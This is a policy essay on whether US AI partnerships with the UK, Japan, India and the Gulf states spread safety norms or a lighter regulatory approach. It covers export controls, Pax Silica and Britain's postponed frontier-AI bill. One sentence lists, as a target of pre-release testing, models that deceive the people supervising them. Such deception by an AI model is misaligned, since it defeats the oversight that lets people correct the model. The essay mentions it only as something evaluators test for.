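# US AI partnerships and the spread of safety norms among middle powers

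## American AI partnerships and what counts as a safety norm

Since 2023 the United States has drawn other governments into its AI industry by licensing exports of advanced chips, signing technology memoranda, issuing joint declarations, testing AI models with foreign institutes and building AI into older defence ties. Its partners include the United Kingdom, Japan, India and three Gulf states: the United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and Qatar. Foreign-policy writers call countries of this rank middle powers. Maddox, O'Sullivan and Jenkins (2026), in *What the Burnham government should do in its foreign policy*, use the term for "a country of international influence that is not the US or China".

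Observers disagree about how US AI partnerships affect safety norms in partner countries. Some expect partners to adopt safety practices, such as testing a model before release, along with the technology. Others think partners adopt only rules against theft and smuggling, or that American pressure weakens the safety rules partners would otherwise write.

### What each side wants

Developers train and run the most capable models, called frontier models, on tens of thousands of specialised chips in large data centres. American firms design most of those chips and build most of the leading models, and China is the only other country with a full range of its own chips and models. Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) treats some dependence on the two countries as unavoidable and offers middle powers four strategies: specialise in one part of the supply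 chain, align with a superpower, share capacity with other countries, or hedge by mixing suppliers. Partnering with Washington is a form of alignment, but few partners rely on it alone. Abu Dhabi's AI investor MGX, for instance, has also invested in a Paris data centre built around the French developer Mistral.

The Gulf states have cheap energy and capital, and they build fast. Before the 2026 war with Iran, connecting a 100-megawatt data centre in the UAE took about 22 months, slightly less than in the United States, according to Just Security's *The Trump Administration Throws Gulf AI a Lifeline* (2026). But the Gulf lacked chips. G42, the UAE's state-backed AI company, had sought 100,000 a year, and its Saudi counterpart Humain spoke of 600,000 over three years, enough for each to hope to train its own frontier models. Some also speculated that Gulf rulers saw American computing on their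 soil as a claim on American protection. Iranian drones and missiles then hit data centres in the UAE and Bahrain.

India starts from a weaker position in hardware. *India Joins Pax Silica*, an article in India's World, lists the gains from joining Pax Silica, the US-led coalition on AI supply chains, as investment, joint research and a voice in standards still under negotiation. The article also warns that India could end up with only the low-value work of packaging and assembling chips.

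American aims are mostly commercial and strategic. When the Commerce Department eased chip exports to the UAE in July 2026, the Federal Register's *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (2026) cited the two countries' defence partnership, Emirati help in the Iran war, more than $1 trillion of Emirati investment in the United States and the UAE's progress in controlling sensitive trade. Freifeld (2026), in *US makes it easier to export Nvidia AI chips and military equipment*, added another reason, the revenue that American technology firms stood to earn. Washington also wants all its partners to help keep the technology away from China. Combs (2026), in *UAE signs San Francisco Declaration for safeguarding sensitive AI technology*, reported in November that ten governments had signed a text against the unauthorised transfer or misuse of such technology. The signatories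 included the UK, Japan, India, the UAE and Qatar, but not Saudi Arabia.

Critics doubt that the UAE deal was a good bargain. A Just Security article found no new Emirati commitments on China or Russia, only a reported promise that G42 would become mostly American-owned. It also pointed to Emirati money in a cryptocurrency venture founded by the families of President Trump and his Middle East envoy. Supporters and critics are both arguing about defence, money and China. If safety practices reach the partners, they arrive alongside deals that governments made for other reasons.

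### Treaty allies and looser partners

The UK and Japan have mutual defence treaties with the United States, the UK through NATO and Japan through a 1960 treaty. India and the Gulf states have titles that ease arms sales and military cooperation but do not commit either side to defend the other. India has been a "Major Defense Partner" since 2016 and the UAE since 2024. Qatar is a "major non-NATO ally", and President Trump announced the same status for Saudi Arabia in November 2025.

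Treaty allies also face pressure, but mostly of a different kind. Britain, Japan and India already belonged to the favoured group in American export law when the UAE joined it in July 2026, so Washington has little to gain from holding up their chip orders. It can still hold up orders from Saudi Arabia and Qatar, which need licences, as it did with the UAE for much of 2025. The Commerce Department reportedly approved sales to the UAE only after pressing the Emiratis to honour their investment pledges.

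The United States has leverage over Britain through trade and the security relationship. Maddox and colleagues call military and intelligence ties with the United States indispensable for now. They describe the Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding memorandum of September 2025, as "essentially frozen" because Washington objects to Britain's digital services tax and online safety rules. The previous British government tried to avoid provoking the Trump administration, but this did not fully protect it.

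India has no alliance with the United States to lose and a long tradition of avoiding blocs, so it is harder to pressure, though trade still matters. When India signed the Pax Silica declaration, the American ambassador presented it as the next step after an interim trade agreement concluded that month, according to Open Magazine's *India Joins Pax Silica Declaration at Global AI Impact Summit*.

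Being a US ally may make no difference to a country's access to the models themselves. In June 2026 the Commerce Department barred foreigners everywhere, with no exception for allies, from using two models made by the American developer Anthropic. The company could not restrict access to Americans alone, so it suspended both models entirely, as the law firm ArentFox Schiff recounts in *As the (Customs and Trade) World Turns* (2026).

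### Timeline, November 2023 to December 2026

- 1–2 November 2023: At Bletchley Park in England, 28 countries and the European Union sign a declaration on the risks of frontier AI. The United States, the UK, Japan, India, Saudi Arabia and the UAE sign; Qatar is not among the signatories.
- 1 April 2024: The American and British AI safety institutes, government bodies that study and test advanced models, agree to work on tests together.
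- 21–22 May 2024: At the Seoul summit, sixteen companies promise to publish plans for managing severe AI risks. G42 is one of them.
- 20–21 November 2024: An international network of AI safety institutes meets for the first time, in San Francisco. Of the six partners, only the UK and Japan belong.
- 15 January 2025: The Biden administration publishes the AI Diffusion Rule, which sorts the world into tiers for chip exports. Nobody ever enforces it.
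- 10–11 February 2025: The United States and the UK decline to sign the closing statement of the Paris summit. Days later the UK renames its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute (UK AISI).
- May 2025: The Commerce Department announces the end of the Diffusion Rule, President Trump tours the Gulf, and the United States and the UAE agree on a framework for AI cooperation.
- June 2025: The US AI Safety Institute becomes the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).
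- 18 September 2025: The United States and the UK sign their Technology Prosperity Deal.
- October 2025: Japan and South Korea sign similar deals.
- November 2025: The Commerce Department authorises exports of 35,000 advanced Nvidia chips to G42 and Humain.
- 12 December 2025: The United States launches Pax Silica.
- December 2025: The network of institutes takes a new name, without the word "safety".
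- 20 February 2026: India signs the Pax Silica declaration on the last day of its AI Impact Summit, sooner than Bhandari (2026), in *India Signs the Pax Silica*, had expected.
- February 2026: American and Israeli strikes on Iran begin.
- June 2026: The Commerce Department restricts two Anthropic models, then eases the restrictions within weeks.
- June 2026: Thirty-five signatories endorse the AI Opportunity Statement, which favours a pro-growth approach to AI policy.
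- June 2026: Ten more countries join Pax Silica, as MLex reported.
- 10 July 2026: The UAE enters the favoured group for American exports.
- November 2026: Ten governments sign the San Francisco Declaration on guarding sensitive AI technology.
- 19 November 2026: New American controls on remote access to chips take effect, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).
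- December 2026: Those controls are in force while the Commerce Department collects comments, due by 18 January 2027.

The word "safety" disappeared from three official names during 2025, but this is weak evidence of a change in practice. UK AISI still tests models for dangerous abilities under its new title. It is more useful to ask what a given practice protects, and from whom.

### Four kinds of practice

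Protecting chips and model weights is a security practice. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model, and anyone who copies them has the model. Protection includes locks, encryption, background checks on staff, and checks on who really owns a customer. It also includes measures to prevent diversion, in which exported chips, or remote access to them, pass to a buyer the exporting state has not approved.

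Testing models is a safety practice. Before release, and often after it, evaluators try to find out whether a model will break into computer systems unaided, deceive the people supervising it, or help a user make a biological weapon. The developer can run these tests itself or let a government institute run them.

Legal duties make good practice mandatory for developers. A statute can require a company to test its models and report serious incidents by a deadline, and fine it if it doesn't. But a legal duty is neither necessary nor sufficient for testing. Some companies give UK AISI their models although no British law requires it, while a law that only requires labels on AI-generated images doesn't lead to any testing.

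Rules on human control of weapons apply to armed forces and determine which decisions about the use of force a person must make, and whether an operator must be able to call off an attack. They spread through alliances, joint exercises and arms sales, and the officials who negotiate them seldom handle chip licences.

Diplomatic language blurs these differences, above all through the word "trusted". In the version of the Pax Silica declaration in NE Global's *U.S. launches “Pax Silica” initiative to unleash AI potential*, the signatories seek to build "only trusted information networks", including data centres. "Trusted" here means free from the control of countries of concern and has no bearing on how a model behaves.

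A hypothetical data centre run by G42 in Abu Dhabi shows how far apart security and safety can be. Under the July 2026 rule, G42 can import advanced American chips without a licence if every end user is also on the approved list. To stay on that list after 6 April 2027, G42 must become an American company or reapply by that date. The Commerce Department's export office, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), keeps an officer in the UAE and works with local authorities to detect chip diversion. Just Security calls the new terms "near-unfettered access", which is a slight overstatement because unlisted firms still need licences and the older bans on certain uses and users still apply.

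Since November, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required a licence before any data centre built on such chips supplies large amounts of computing to companies headquartered in China or in other countries under an American arms embargo. Operators must therefore also trace their customers' direct and indirect owners.

Even if G42 keeps every chip in the building, rents no computing time to Chinese companies, and protects the model weights from theft, an approved tenant could still train a new model there and release it without checking whether it will write working malware for anyone who asks. The tenant would not have broken any of these conditions, because they govern who gets the chips and who uses them.

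Security still matters to safety. Someone who steals a model's weights can train away its refusals, undoing much of the developer's safety work. BIS justifies the November rule by citing the harm an adversary could do with advanced models, including through weapons of mass destruction. The rule denies that adversary computing power but does not change the partner's own models.

### How a practice crosses a border

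Political scientists have studied for decades how governments come to adopt one another's policies. Simmons, Dobbin and Garrett (2006), in *Introduction*, define policy diffusion as occurring when a government's decisions are "systematically conditioned by prior policy choices made in other countries". Their null hypothesis, which they would need evidence to reject, is that each government decided independently. They describe four mechanisms that could link the decisions: coercion, competition, learning and emulation.

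Under coercion, a powerful state changes a weaker one's incentives through force, money, market access or control of expertise. Licence conditions on chips fit this description closely. To show that coercion spread a policy, a researcher must identify the coercing state, show that it wanted the policy and trace how it applied pressure. Washington attached "rigorous security and reporting requirements" to the Gulf chip sales of November 2025, so coercion can explain why Gulf firms guard their chips. It can explain model testing only where American officials asked for testing. Coercion can also work against regulation, as in the dispute over Britain's online safety rules.

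However, governments sometimes welcome outside conditions because these help them do what they already wanted, a point Simmons and colleagues take from research on the International Monetary Fund. For example, an Emirati official who favours strict export controls may be glad to say that the Americans insist on them.

Competition spreads policies between rivals of similar standing. A government copies a policy because it fears losing investment or exports to a neighbour that already has it. The Gulf race for data centres is an obvious place for this to happen, and Just Security expects Saudi Arabia and Israel to seek the terms that the UAE obtained. Rivals might tighten their chip security to qualify, or they might equally drop a planned duty on developers for fear that the next data centre will go elsewhere. The theory allows for both, and a change in one country soon after a change in its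 closest competitor would be evidence for it.

Learning means that officials change their minds because of evidence. Joint testing between AI safety institutes is the most likely channel, since engineers who run the same tests on the same model can see whose method finds more. If a partner has learned from joint testing, there should be some sign that a method worked before the partner adopted it. Officials can still draw the wrong conclusions, because they tend to study the cases they happen to know about, and Simmons and colleagues stress that nothing guarantees they reach the truth.

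Under emulation, governments copy what respected peers do because it has come to seem proper for a modern state, even without signs that it works. *The Global Diffusion of Public Policies* (2011) traces such ideas to expert communities and international organisations. Summits and joint declarations are the natural channel for spreading them. Japan opened an AI safety institute in February 2024, three months after the Bletchley summit. This looks more like emulation than learning, because no institute anywhere yet had a record to learn from.

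These mechanisms explain single decisions. In *International Norm Dynamics and Political Change*, Finnemore and Sikkink (1998) describe how a practice becomes a norm, which they define as "a standard of appropriate behavior for actors with a given identity". A norm includes a sense that one ought to comply, so a company that tests its models only to obtain chips is meeting a condition rather than following a norm, and it may stop when the condition lapses.

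Finnemore and Sikkink describe the life cycle of a norm in three stages. The norm emerges when committed advocates persuade a first group of states. It then cascades as other states imitate the leaders for the sake of conformity, legitimacy or self-esteem. Finally, states internalise the norm and stop debating it. A tipping point separates the first two stages, and they rarely find it before about a third of all states have adopted the norm. For example, twenty states had given women the vote by 1930, after more than eighty years of campaigning, and some 48 more did so in the next twenty years.

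Norms can spread without great powers leading. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain. Support for the ban on anti-personnel landmines grew from about 60 states in May 1997 to 124 that December, although the United States refused to join. Some states are nonetheless critical because a norm cannot achieve its purpose without them. The United States is critical to a norm of testing frontier models because most of the developers are there. If every middle power accepted such a norm and the United States rejected it, most frontier models would still come from developers based outside the countries that accepted it.

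Partner countries also change the norms they adopt. In *How Ideas Spread* (2004), a study of Southeast Asian diplomacy, Amitav Acharya called this norm localisation, in which local leaders select the parts of a foreign norm that fit their existing beliefs and rebuild the rest. Southeast Asian governments accepted regular security talks in a form that suited their consensual style, but resisted humanitarian intervention because it conflicted with their principle of non-interference. An Indian version of model testing might likewise concentrate on errors in Indian languages or on harm to users of public services, and anyone looking only for a copy of American practice would miss it.

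### A test for transmission

From here on, "transmission" means that a partner adopts a practice it would not have adopted without the partnership. Evidence that a partner has adopted a practice can come at three levels. The practice may appear in a text, such as a declaration, a contract or a law. It may then appear in an institution with staff, a budget and the power to act. Finally, it may appear in behaviour, as when an evaluator tests a model, a developer delays a release or a ministry imposes a fine. Texts are public and take little effort to produce, so they are the easiest evidence to find and the weakest. Behaviour is the strongest evidence, but companies and armed forces often keep it secret.

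Dates help to show whether the partnership caused the adoption. G42 made its safety promise at Seoul in May 2024, a year before the United States and the UAE agreed on their AI framework, so the framework cannot have produced the promise, though it could have affected whether G42 kept it. Britain likewise announced its institute in November 2023, almost two years before the Technology Prosperity Deal. Where dates do not settle the question, comparing states may. If states without an American partnership adopted the same practice at about the same time, the partnership probably added little. If the states most dependent on American chips adopted it fastest, coercion becomes more plausible.

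Emirati export controls show how the test works on a security practice. The US and the UAE have worked on these controls together for years, and the Federal Register notice describes the result as a functioning system for controlling strategic trade, which is good evidence of an institution. The partnership also plausibly helped bring the system about, since the prospect of better export status gave the UAE an incentive to build it. The evidence about behaviour is weaker, because the notice comes from the same American agency that granted the better status and had to justify it.

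## The view that access on trusted terms spreads good practice

Supporters of the American partnerships want more results like the Emirati export controls. They argue that a government that buys American AI also adopts American rules for handling it, and that refusing to sell would send the same buyer to China. The most prominent supporter is Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state who runs Pax Silica. G42 and several analysts in Washington make much of the same case, as David Sacks did when he was White House AI adviser. Each of these supporters stresses a different part of the argument.

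### The Chinese alternative

Sacks said in May 2025 that turning the Gulf states away would drive them "into the arms of China" and create a "Huawei Belt and Road", as quoted in Fox Business' *Trump's AI czar says it's 'very important' to partner with Middle East*. Huawei is China's leading maker of AI chips, and the Belt and Road is Beijing's programme of building infrastructure abroad. Two months later the White House made the same argument in its AI Action Plan, calling a failure to meet foreign demand "an unforced error", as quoted in PYMNTS's *President Trump's AI Action Plan Calls for Chatbot Free Speech*.

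Chinese companies already have a foothold. Abu Dhabi's online government services run on Tencent's cloud, and Huawei's cloud business is helping the Saudi government build a data platform, according to Lawfare's *How Washington Could Leverage Its Gulf AI Deals*. The America First Policy Institute, a think tank founded by veterans of the first Trump administration, makes the fullest case for exports in *Exporting American AI to Create Jobs, Grow Our Economy, and Beat China*. Its examples include Transsion, Africa's largest smartphone company, which began building Chinese AI models into its phones in 2025. As a result, the institute says, more than 40 per cent of the continent's smartphone users now get a Chinese model by default.

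Supporters expect Chinese suppliers to attach worse terms, or none. The institute points to Chinese models that refuse to discuss the Tiananmen Square killings or Taiwan's independence. In *The Purpose and Promise of Pax Silica*, Bean worries more about security and thinks countries without an American partnership may settle for less secure systems.

This reasoning leads Helberg to accept partners that have done business with China. In a January 2026 conversation transcribed in Hudson Institute's *Pax Silica* (2026), he said that many countries did so when it was politically acceptable, and that a government that applied a "purity test" would soon run out of friends. When a reporter asked about mineral-rich countries on good terms with Beijing, such as Vietnam and Kazakhstan, he answered that competing means meeting people where they are. The United States may have become less patient since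 then. In August, Stanciuc's *Pax Silica* (2026) reported on a draft American letter warning the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement that they could not also join China's rival framework.

### Conditions, staff and habits

Helberg grants that every export spreads American technology and so slightly erodes the American lead. He still wants "everyone on the American stack", meaning the full range of products from chips and data centres to models and applications, because the US cannot win with technology that nobody uses, however good it is. To manage the risk, he would "trust but verify", requiring partners to put specific safeguards in place rather than relying on their word alone.

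A seller with something scarce can ask for a good deal. The America First Policy Institute proposes three kinds of check:

- Location verification would show that a chip is where it should be. A trusted server sends the chip a signal and times the reply. No signal travels faster than light, so a quick reply proves that the chip is within a certain distance. The institute cites an estimate that a version using only software could cover all the relevant chips for as little as $1 million over several years.
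- Customer checks would oblige large data centres, for instance those with the power of 1,000 Nvidia H100 chips or more, to establish who is renting their computers.
- Workload verification would show what the customer is doing. Training a model moves far more data between racks of servers than running a finished one, so an operator could measure the traffic and recognise training without reading the data.

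The institute would attach these checks to the American AI Exports Program, which President Trump created in July 2025. Under the program, groups of companies sell complete AI packages abroad with federal financing and faster licensing. Officials who control the money and the licenses can turn down a package that lacks the checks.

Washington has also said openly that it wants partners to copy its rules. The AI Action Plan, as quoted by MeriTalk, aims to "induce key allies to adopt complementary AI protection systems and export controls". This is clear evidence of Washington's intent, which any argument that it coerced its partners would need, but it covers only security practices.

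G42 is the clearest example of a firm that changed to meet American conditions. After American lawmakers questioned its dealings with China, it cut business ties with Chinese firms in November 2023. The next year, according to Semafor's *G42 leans on security in US chip talks* (2025), it obtained licences for Nvidia chips and a partnership with Microsoft. A spokesperson said that G42 had built its security system "to meet and exceed license conditions". Running such a system takes people who screen customers, keep records and answer inspectors. An opinion article in the Washington Examiner proposes going further by sending American technicians to train the buyers, followed by regular visits and reports.

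Supporters expect this work to become routine and spread from one buyer to the next. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute described the chip approvals of November 2025 as a template for the rest of the Gulf, East Africa and South Asia. He urged the Commerce Department to publish its security requirements so that every partner would follow the same ones. This request is sensible because governments such as Kenya's or Sri Lanka's would struggle to adopt requirements they cannot read.

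The step from guarding chips to testing models gets much less attention. The America First Policy Institute argues that standards spread with technology, and recalls how the European mobile phone standard, GSM, beat a technically better American rival because more companies relied on it. But the American standards it hopes to spread are mostly tools for writing AI software and connecting programs. They make products work together, and a developer can use all of them without testing a model for dangerous abilities.

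### What a partner stands to lose

Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute argues in Jerusalem Strategic Tribune's *A Peace Etched in Silicon* (2026) that a country that builds its digital infrastructure on American chips, clouds and models will find it expensive to switch for decades. Supporters expect this to encourage good conduct, because a partner that lets chips leak to China puts at risk its next shipment and the systems it already runs. The UAE has also committed to a $1.4 trillion framework for investment in the United States. In March 2026, while Iranian missiles were falling on the country, its ambassador in Washington wrote that the framework would stay on track (Combs, *UAE's use of American GPUs makes US tech a 'dominant standard'*, 2026).

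Critics view this dependence less favourably. Chatham House's *Trump's AI Action Plan seeks customers, not partners* (2025) describes the export packages as a way to tie other countries into dependent technology systems. Fedasiuk shares some of this concern and warns that Washington will provoke a backlash if it treats its partners as vassals. He also doubts that hardware is enough, because he expects AI to serve repression or division in any society that imports it without civic defences. He thinks only some of the partners will want standards that let citizens check whether a picture or recording is real.

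### Why protection against theft comes first

Supporters rank protection against theft above other safety practices because the others depend on it. A developer can train a model to refuse dangerous requests, monitor how customers use it, suspend accounts or withdraw the model. Once a thief has the weights, the developer can no longer monitor users or shut off the stolen copy, and the trained refusals offer little protection. Chip smuggling poses a similar risk, because a buyer who smuggles in enough chips can train a new model without safeguards.

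The danger is real. In December 2025 American authorities broke up a network that had moved at least $160 million in AI chips, and in January 2026 a court convicted a former Google engineer of stealing AI trade secrets for China. The America First Policy Institute, which lists both cases, believes that such smuggling and theft have kept China from falling irrecoverably behind. Combs reports that a co-founder of the server maker Super Micro was indicted in March 2026 over an alleged scheme to send American AI servers to China.

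But some supporters play down the risk. Sacks called fears about chips sold to the UAE "bogus", and argued that Iran would not be bombing Emirati data centres if they served China. He told The National (2025) that AI chips are more like mainframe computers than diamonds in a briefcase. Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, made the same point, noting that the racks weigh tonnes. If smuggling is so hard, strict conditions on chips add little protection, and it is odd to count them as the main benefit of the deals. The institute answers that the risk varies by place. It considers the UAE a minor risk and Malaysia a hub for diversion, and complains that exporters to the Gulf faced close scrutiny while large shipments to Malaysia faced almost none.

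### Why supporters see regulation as a danger

Many holders of this view consider heavy AI regulation itself a threat. Vice President JD Vance told the Paris summit in February 2025 that the AI future would not be won by "hand-wringing about safety", according to the Council on Foreign Relations. Helberg's favourite example is the European Union. He told the Hudson audience that Europeans want their own Google or OpenAI but have passed an AI law that "basically ensures that they're not going to have an AI industry".

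This is partly an argument about economic growth and partly one about who will set the rules. A country that drives its developers away will still use AI, but it will have to take what foreigners build. If regulation slows American companies too, Chinese systems may become the world's default, on Chinese terms. On this reasoning, a strict safety law can leave the world less safe even if every clause is sensible. The America First Policy Institute makes a related complaint that the Biden administration's Diffusion Rule needlessly alienated an ally by ranking Portugal below the United Kingdom for chip exports.

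Helberg told a House committee in February 2026 that he believed in "AI opportunity, not AI trepidation" and would resist burdensome foreign regulations that reach across borders, according to New India Abroad's *U.S. pushes Pax Silica in AI era pivot*. The institute mentions discouraging burdensome foreign regulation as one form of diplomatic support under the AI Exports Program, so the programme that would bring security conditions to a partner could also bring pressure against the partner's own rules.

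### Is this safety or security?

Even someone who accepts most of this argument can object that it is about security. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) quotes Helberg as saying in June 2026 that the administration views danger "through the prism of threats to our critical infrastructure and cyber security". Soliman's list of what the standards should cover runs from the physical protection of sites to cybersecurity and leaks to restricted countries. None of this deals with how a model behaves. If "safety" comes to mean keeping technology from China, a partner could meet every American demand and still host untested models, as in the hypothetical case of the Abu Dhabi data centre.

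The best reply from supporters of this view comes from Helberg's defence of the June 2026 restrictions on two Anthropic models. In *Anthropic, China and why Pax Silica architect thinks the US can keep AI lead* (Seth, 2026), he said the government feared cyberattacks on American and allied infrastructure and wanted a process for releasing the models safely. Officials were therefore worried about what the models could do in the wrong hands, which safety evaluators also test for, so security and safety are hard to separate in such a case.

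Supporters could add that security controls and safety oversight need some of the same tools. A government that wants large new models tested has to know when somebody is training one, and it could find out through workload verification. G42 already monitors its data centres for signs that a customer is building a model large enough to worry national security officials, according to Semafor. The State Department also takes some interest in ordinary harms. In July 2026 it joined the Hoover Institution (2026) in gathering foreign policymakers and AI companies to discuss topics that included fraud and risks to children online.

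This reply addresses misuse by outsiders well but is weak on failures of the model itself. A partner with excellent monitoring would know that someone was training a model, but would still have to decide to test it.

### The facts in dispute

The case depends on several factual claims:

- *Chinese firms can supply what Washington withholds.* ChinaTalk disputes this for chips, because China is so short of them that each one sent to the Gulf would be one fewer at home. The America First Policy Institute concedes the shortage but expects it to ease as China stockpiles chipmaking equipment. Just Security treated the matter as an open question after the Gulf deals of May 2025. Models are easier to export, since sending a copy abroad uses up no chips.
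- *Partners want the American package.* The New Lines Institute calls this untested, and suggests that pressure to buy everything from one country could push allies to cultivate China as a hedge.
- *Washington will keep its conditions and reward those who meet them.* In October 2025 it approved chips for American companies in the UAE but not for G42, despite G42's security system. By mid-2026, the America First Policy Institute says, the administration had dropped many of its requirements for the Gulf.
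- *Compliance changes what a partner does beyond the terms of the licence.* Good evidence would be a firm that began testing its models because of the staff and routines it had built to protect its chips.
- *Dangerous abilities spread mainly through theft and diversion.* This is doubtful wherever developers publish their weights. Many American companies already use Chinese models of this kind, which anyone can download and alter.

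## The view that Washington now exports a lighter approach to safety

Helberg and his allies count lighter regulation among the benefits of an American partnership, while critics see it as the main harm. The critics argue that partner governments adopt American impatience with AI safety as well as American technology, and then drop or postpone planned rules. The best-documented criticism comes from Britain, where Labour ministers promised in 2024 to introduce a law on testing frontier models and still have not done so.

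American officials openly prefer a lighter approach to safety. Kratsios (2026), in *Remarks by Director Michael Kratsios at the India AI Impact Summit*, said in Delhi that a focus on "safety and speculative risks" holds back competition and cuts developing countries off from the AI economy. "We totally reject global governance of AI," he added. American diplomats also have instructions to act on this preference. The executive order behind the AI Exports Program, *Promoting the Export of the American AI Technology Stack* (Federal Register, 2025), makes the secretary of state responsible for helping partner countries create "pro-innovation regulatory" environments and for analysing foreign rules that may put American products at a disadvantage.

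Kratsios supports some regulation. He said rules protecting the public are necessary to earn its trust, mentioning children and workers, and favoured separate rules for each industry or use. The general duty to test frontier models for dangerous abilities, which British ministers had promised, does not fit that approach.

Critics describe three ways in which American preferences could change a partner's rules: by example, by bargain, and by crowding out other work.

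### Example

When the leading AI power stops talking about safety, smaller governments may conclude that serious countries no longer do. Critics point to one week in February 2025, when Vance gave his Paris speech, Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the summit statement, and, three days after the speech, the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of AI, said the government seemed to be "pivoting away from 'safety' towards 'national security'", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. The New York-based AI Now Institute criticised the British institute's new partnership with a defence ministry laboratory in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute Transition*, arguing that frontier models carry security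 risks of their own.

The institute's chair, Ian Hogarth, replied that it had focused on security from the start. MacKenzie's *UK Renames AI Institute Following Paris Summit* reported that Brad Carson, a former congressman who heads the campaign group Americans for Responsible Innovation, cared less about the name than about the work, which he said "needs to go on". Most of the work continued, but the remit shrank. The Independent's *Experts ‘deeply concerned’ as Government agency drops focus on bias in AI* reported that the institute would no longer study bias or freedom of speech, although the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, insisted that its work "won't change".

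The dates only partly support the view that others imitated Washington. Britain dropped the word "safety" four months before the American institute did, so it cannot have copied the American name. It might have been following Vance's speech three days earlier, but governments seldom rename an institute that quickly, and officials had probably already planned the change. The government also denied that it had refused to sign in Paris in order to align with Washington, according to eWeek's *UK Renames AI Body, Signaling Shift Toward Innovation Over Safety*. Tech Brew (2025) described a similar change of mood in the European Union that month, "whether because of the Trump administration's cues or not". The Network of institutes is better evidence of imitation, since it dropped "safety" six months after its American member.

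The argument would be stronger if an institute stopped testing for some danger soon after its American counterpart did, without a scientific reason. Leaders who keep warning about AI in front of American officials are evidence against it, and Britain now has several. Prime Minister Andy Burnham warned about unconstrained AI in his first speech at the United Nations, in September 2026, on the day he met President Trump (Lawless, 2026, *Trump praises new British PM Andy Burnham but slams UK deal*). Burnham also wants to broker a global AI agreement during Britain's G20 presidency in 2027 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Andy Burnham seeks global AI deal via UK G20 presidency*). Kratsios rejects agreements of this kind.

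### Bargain

A partner might also give up a safety rule in return for chips, investment or lower tariffs. In *What would a UK-US economic deal really look like?*, John Springford of the Centre for European Reform, a think tank, suggested that a narrow technology deal could include a British promise to regulate AI in a similar way to the United States.

The Technology Prosperity Deal of September 2025 came close to this, with the US and UK governments agreeing to work on "pro-innovation AI policy frameworks". Pinsent Masons' *US-UK deal envisages policy to support AI adoption* says the deal could shape British law for years. However, Hogan Lovells' *U.S./UK Tech Prosperity Deal* (2025) notes that it does not commit either government to change any particular law. Nick Dearden of the campaign group Global Justice Now objected that "we don't know what we have given away", Common Dreams reported.

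To show that a bargain took place, critics need evidence that a partner was preparing a safety rule, that American officials wanted it dropped, and that the partner dropped or softened it for that reason. Their case would be weaker if the partner passed the rule anyway, or if its own ministers and companies had wanted to delay it all along.

### Britain's postponed AI law

In 2023 nine companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic, agreed to let governments test their frontier models before deployment. The British bill would have made this promise a legal duty, and in November 2024 Kyle said he would legislate within a year. In February 2025, anonymous Labour sources told The Guardian that ministers were holding the bill back until at least the summer to please the Trump administration. Chi Onwurah, the Labour chair of Parliament's science and technology committee, said the committee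 had asked whether the delay was a response to criticism from Vance and Elon Musk. According to *Fears Grow Over Delay of UK AI Safety Bill to Appease Trump Camp* (Jackson, 2025), the government answered that it still intended to legislate and was refining its proposals to encourage innovation and investment.

British ministers had domestic reasons to wait. A week before Trump took office, they had published a plan that put AI-driven growth first. In the autumn of 2026 the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said that Britain lacked the energy and data centres to build superintelligence, that copyright law already made it illegal to train a frontier model there, and that he would not "do a bill for the sake of doing a bill". A lawyer consulted for *UK wants to lead the world on frontier AI safety* (Breese, 2026) thought Narayan was overstating the law, since copyright owners can sue a developer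 but training is not forbidden. His explanation also covers only models built in Britain, while the British mostly use models built elsewhere.

The best evidence for a bargain comes from the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, who opposes a legal duty of independent testing before release. On 6 December 2026 he told the BBC that Britain might legislate and find that it had "lost access to the frontier models". Officials also fear that UK AISI could lose its early access to American tools if Britain creates a new regulator, according to Constantin (2026), in *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could pass’*. The Labour MP Liam Byrne disagrees, and says Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

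Reynolds described a fear but did not report any American threat. He also did not specify who would cut Britain off. A company could withhold its models to avoid the tests, or the American government could block them for its own reasons. But a partner that expects a penalty may hold back without being threatened. British diplomats had shown similar caution days before Burnham took office, when they tried to reassure Trump officials that he would not target American technology firms, according to PoliticsHome's *UK Diplomats Sought To Reassure US Over Tech Policy* (2026).

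Reynolds also argued that no single country can regulate frontier AI alone, a reason that has little to do with pleasing Washington. The government wants an international agreement before a domestic law, according to Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026). It is also still seeking testing powers, so it is unlikely to have traded away its right to test. In October, according to Smith (2026) in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, it proposed a clause in a cybersecurity bill that would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and test their systems.

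### Taxes, platforms and source code

American pressure is much easier to document on digital taxes and online platforms. Trump has threatened 100 per cent tariffs on countries that introduce digital taxes, according to Kirkwood's *The UK-US Tech Deal Exposes the Limits of Britain's AI Ambitions* (2026). The Technology Prosperity Deal depended on "substantive progress" in wider trade talks, ITPro reported in *UK’s ‘Tech Prosperity Deal' with US hits rocky ground*. By October 2026 Britain had kept the digital tax and the online safety rules that helped stall the deal, though it had offered to discuss the tax. Kirkwood questions what Britain would gain by conceding, because companies have already abandoned some of the investments announced alongside the deal.

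South Korea has signed a similar technology deal and come under heavier pressure. In a trade agreement with Washington, it promised that its digital laws would not discriminate against American companies or put "unnecessary barriers" in their way. ITIF, a Washington think tank that opposes Korea's planned law on online platforms, argued in *Korean Government Should Push Against the Misleading Fairness Act* (2025) that this promise should end such legislation. The head of Korea's antitrust agency admitted that American trade policy had made new platform laws difficult to introduce, according to Free Press Journal's *US Trade Concerns Delay South Korea’s Push For New Laws*. In January 2026 Vance warned the Korean prime minister against penalising American technology firms, and days later Trump threatened to raise tariffs to 25 per cent (Bloomberg Law's *US Trade Spat With South Korea Driven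 by Tech Laws, Gridlock* (2026)).

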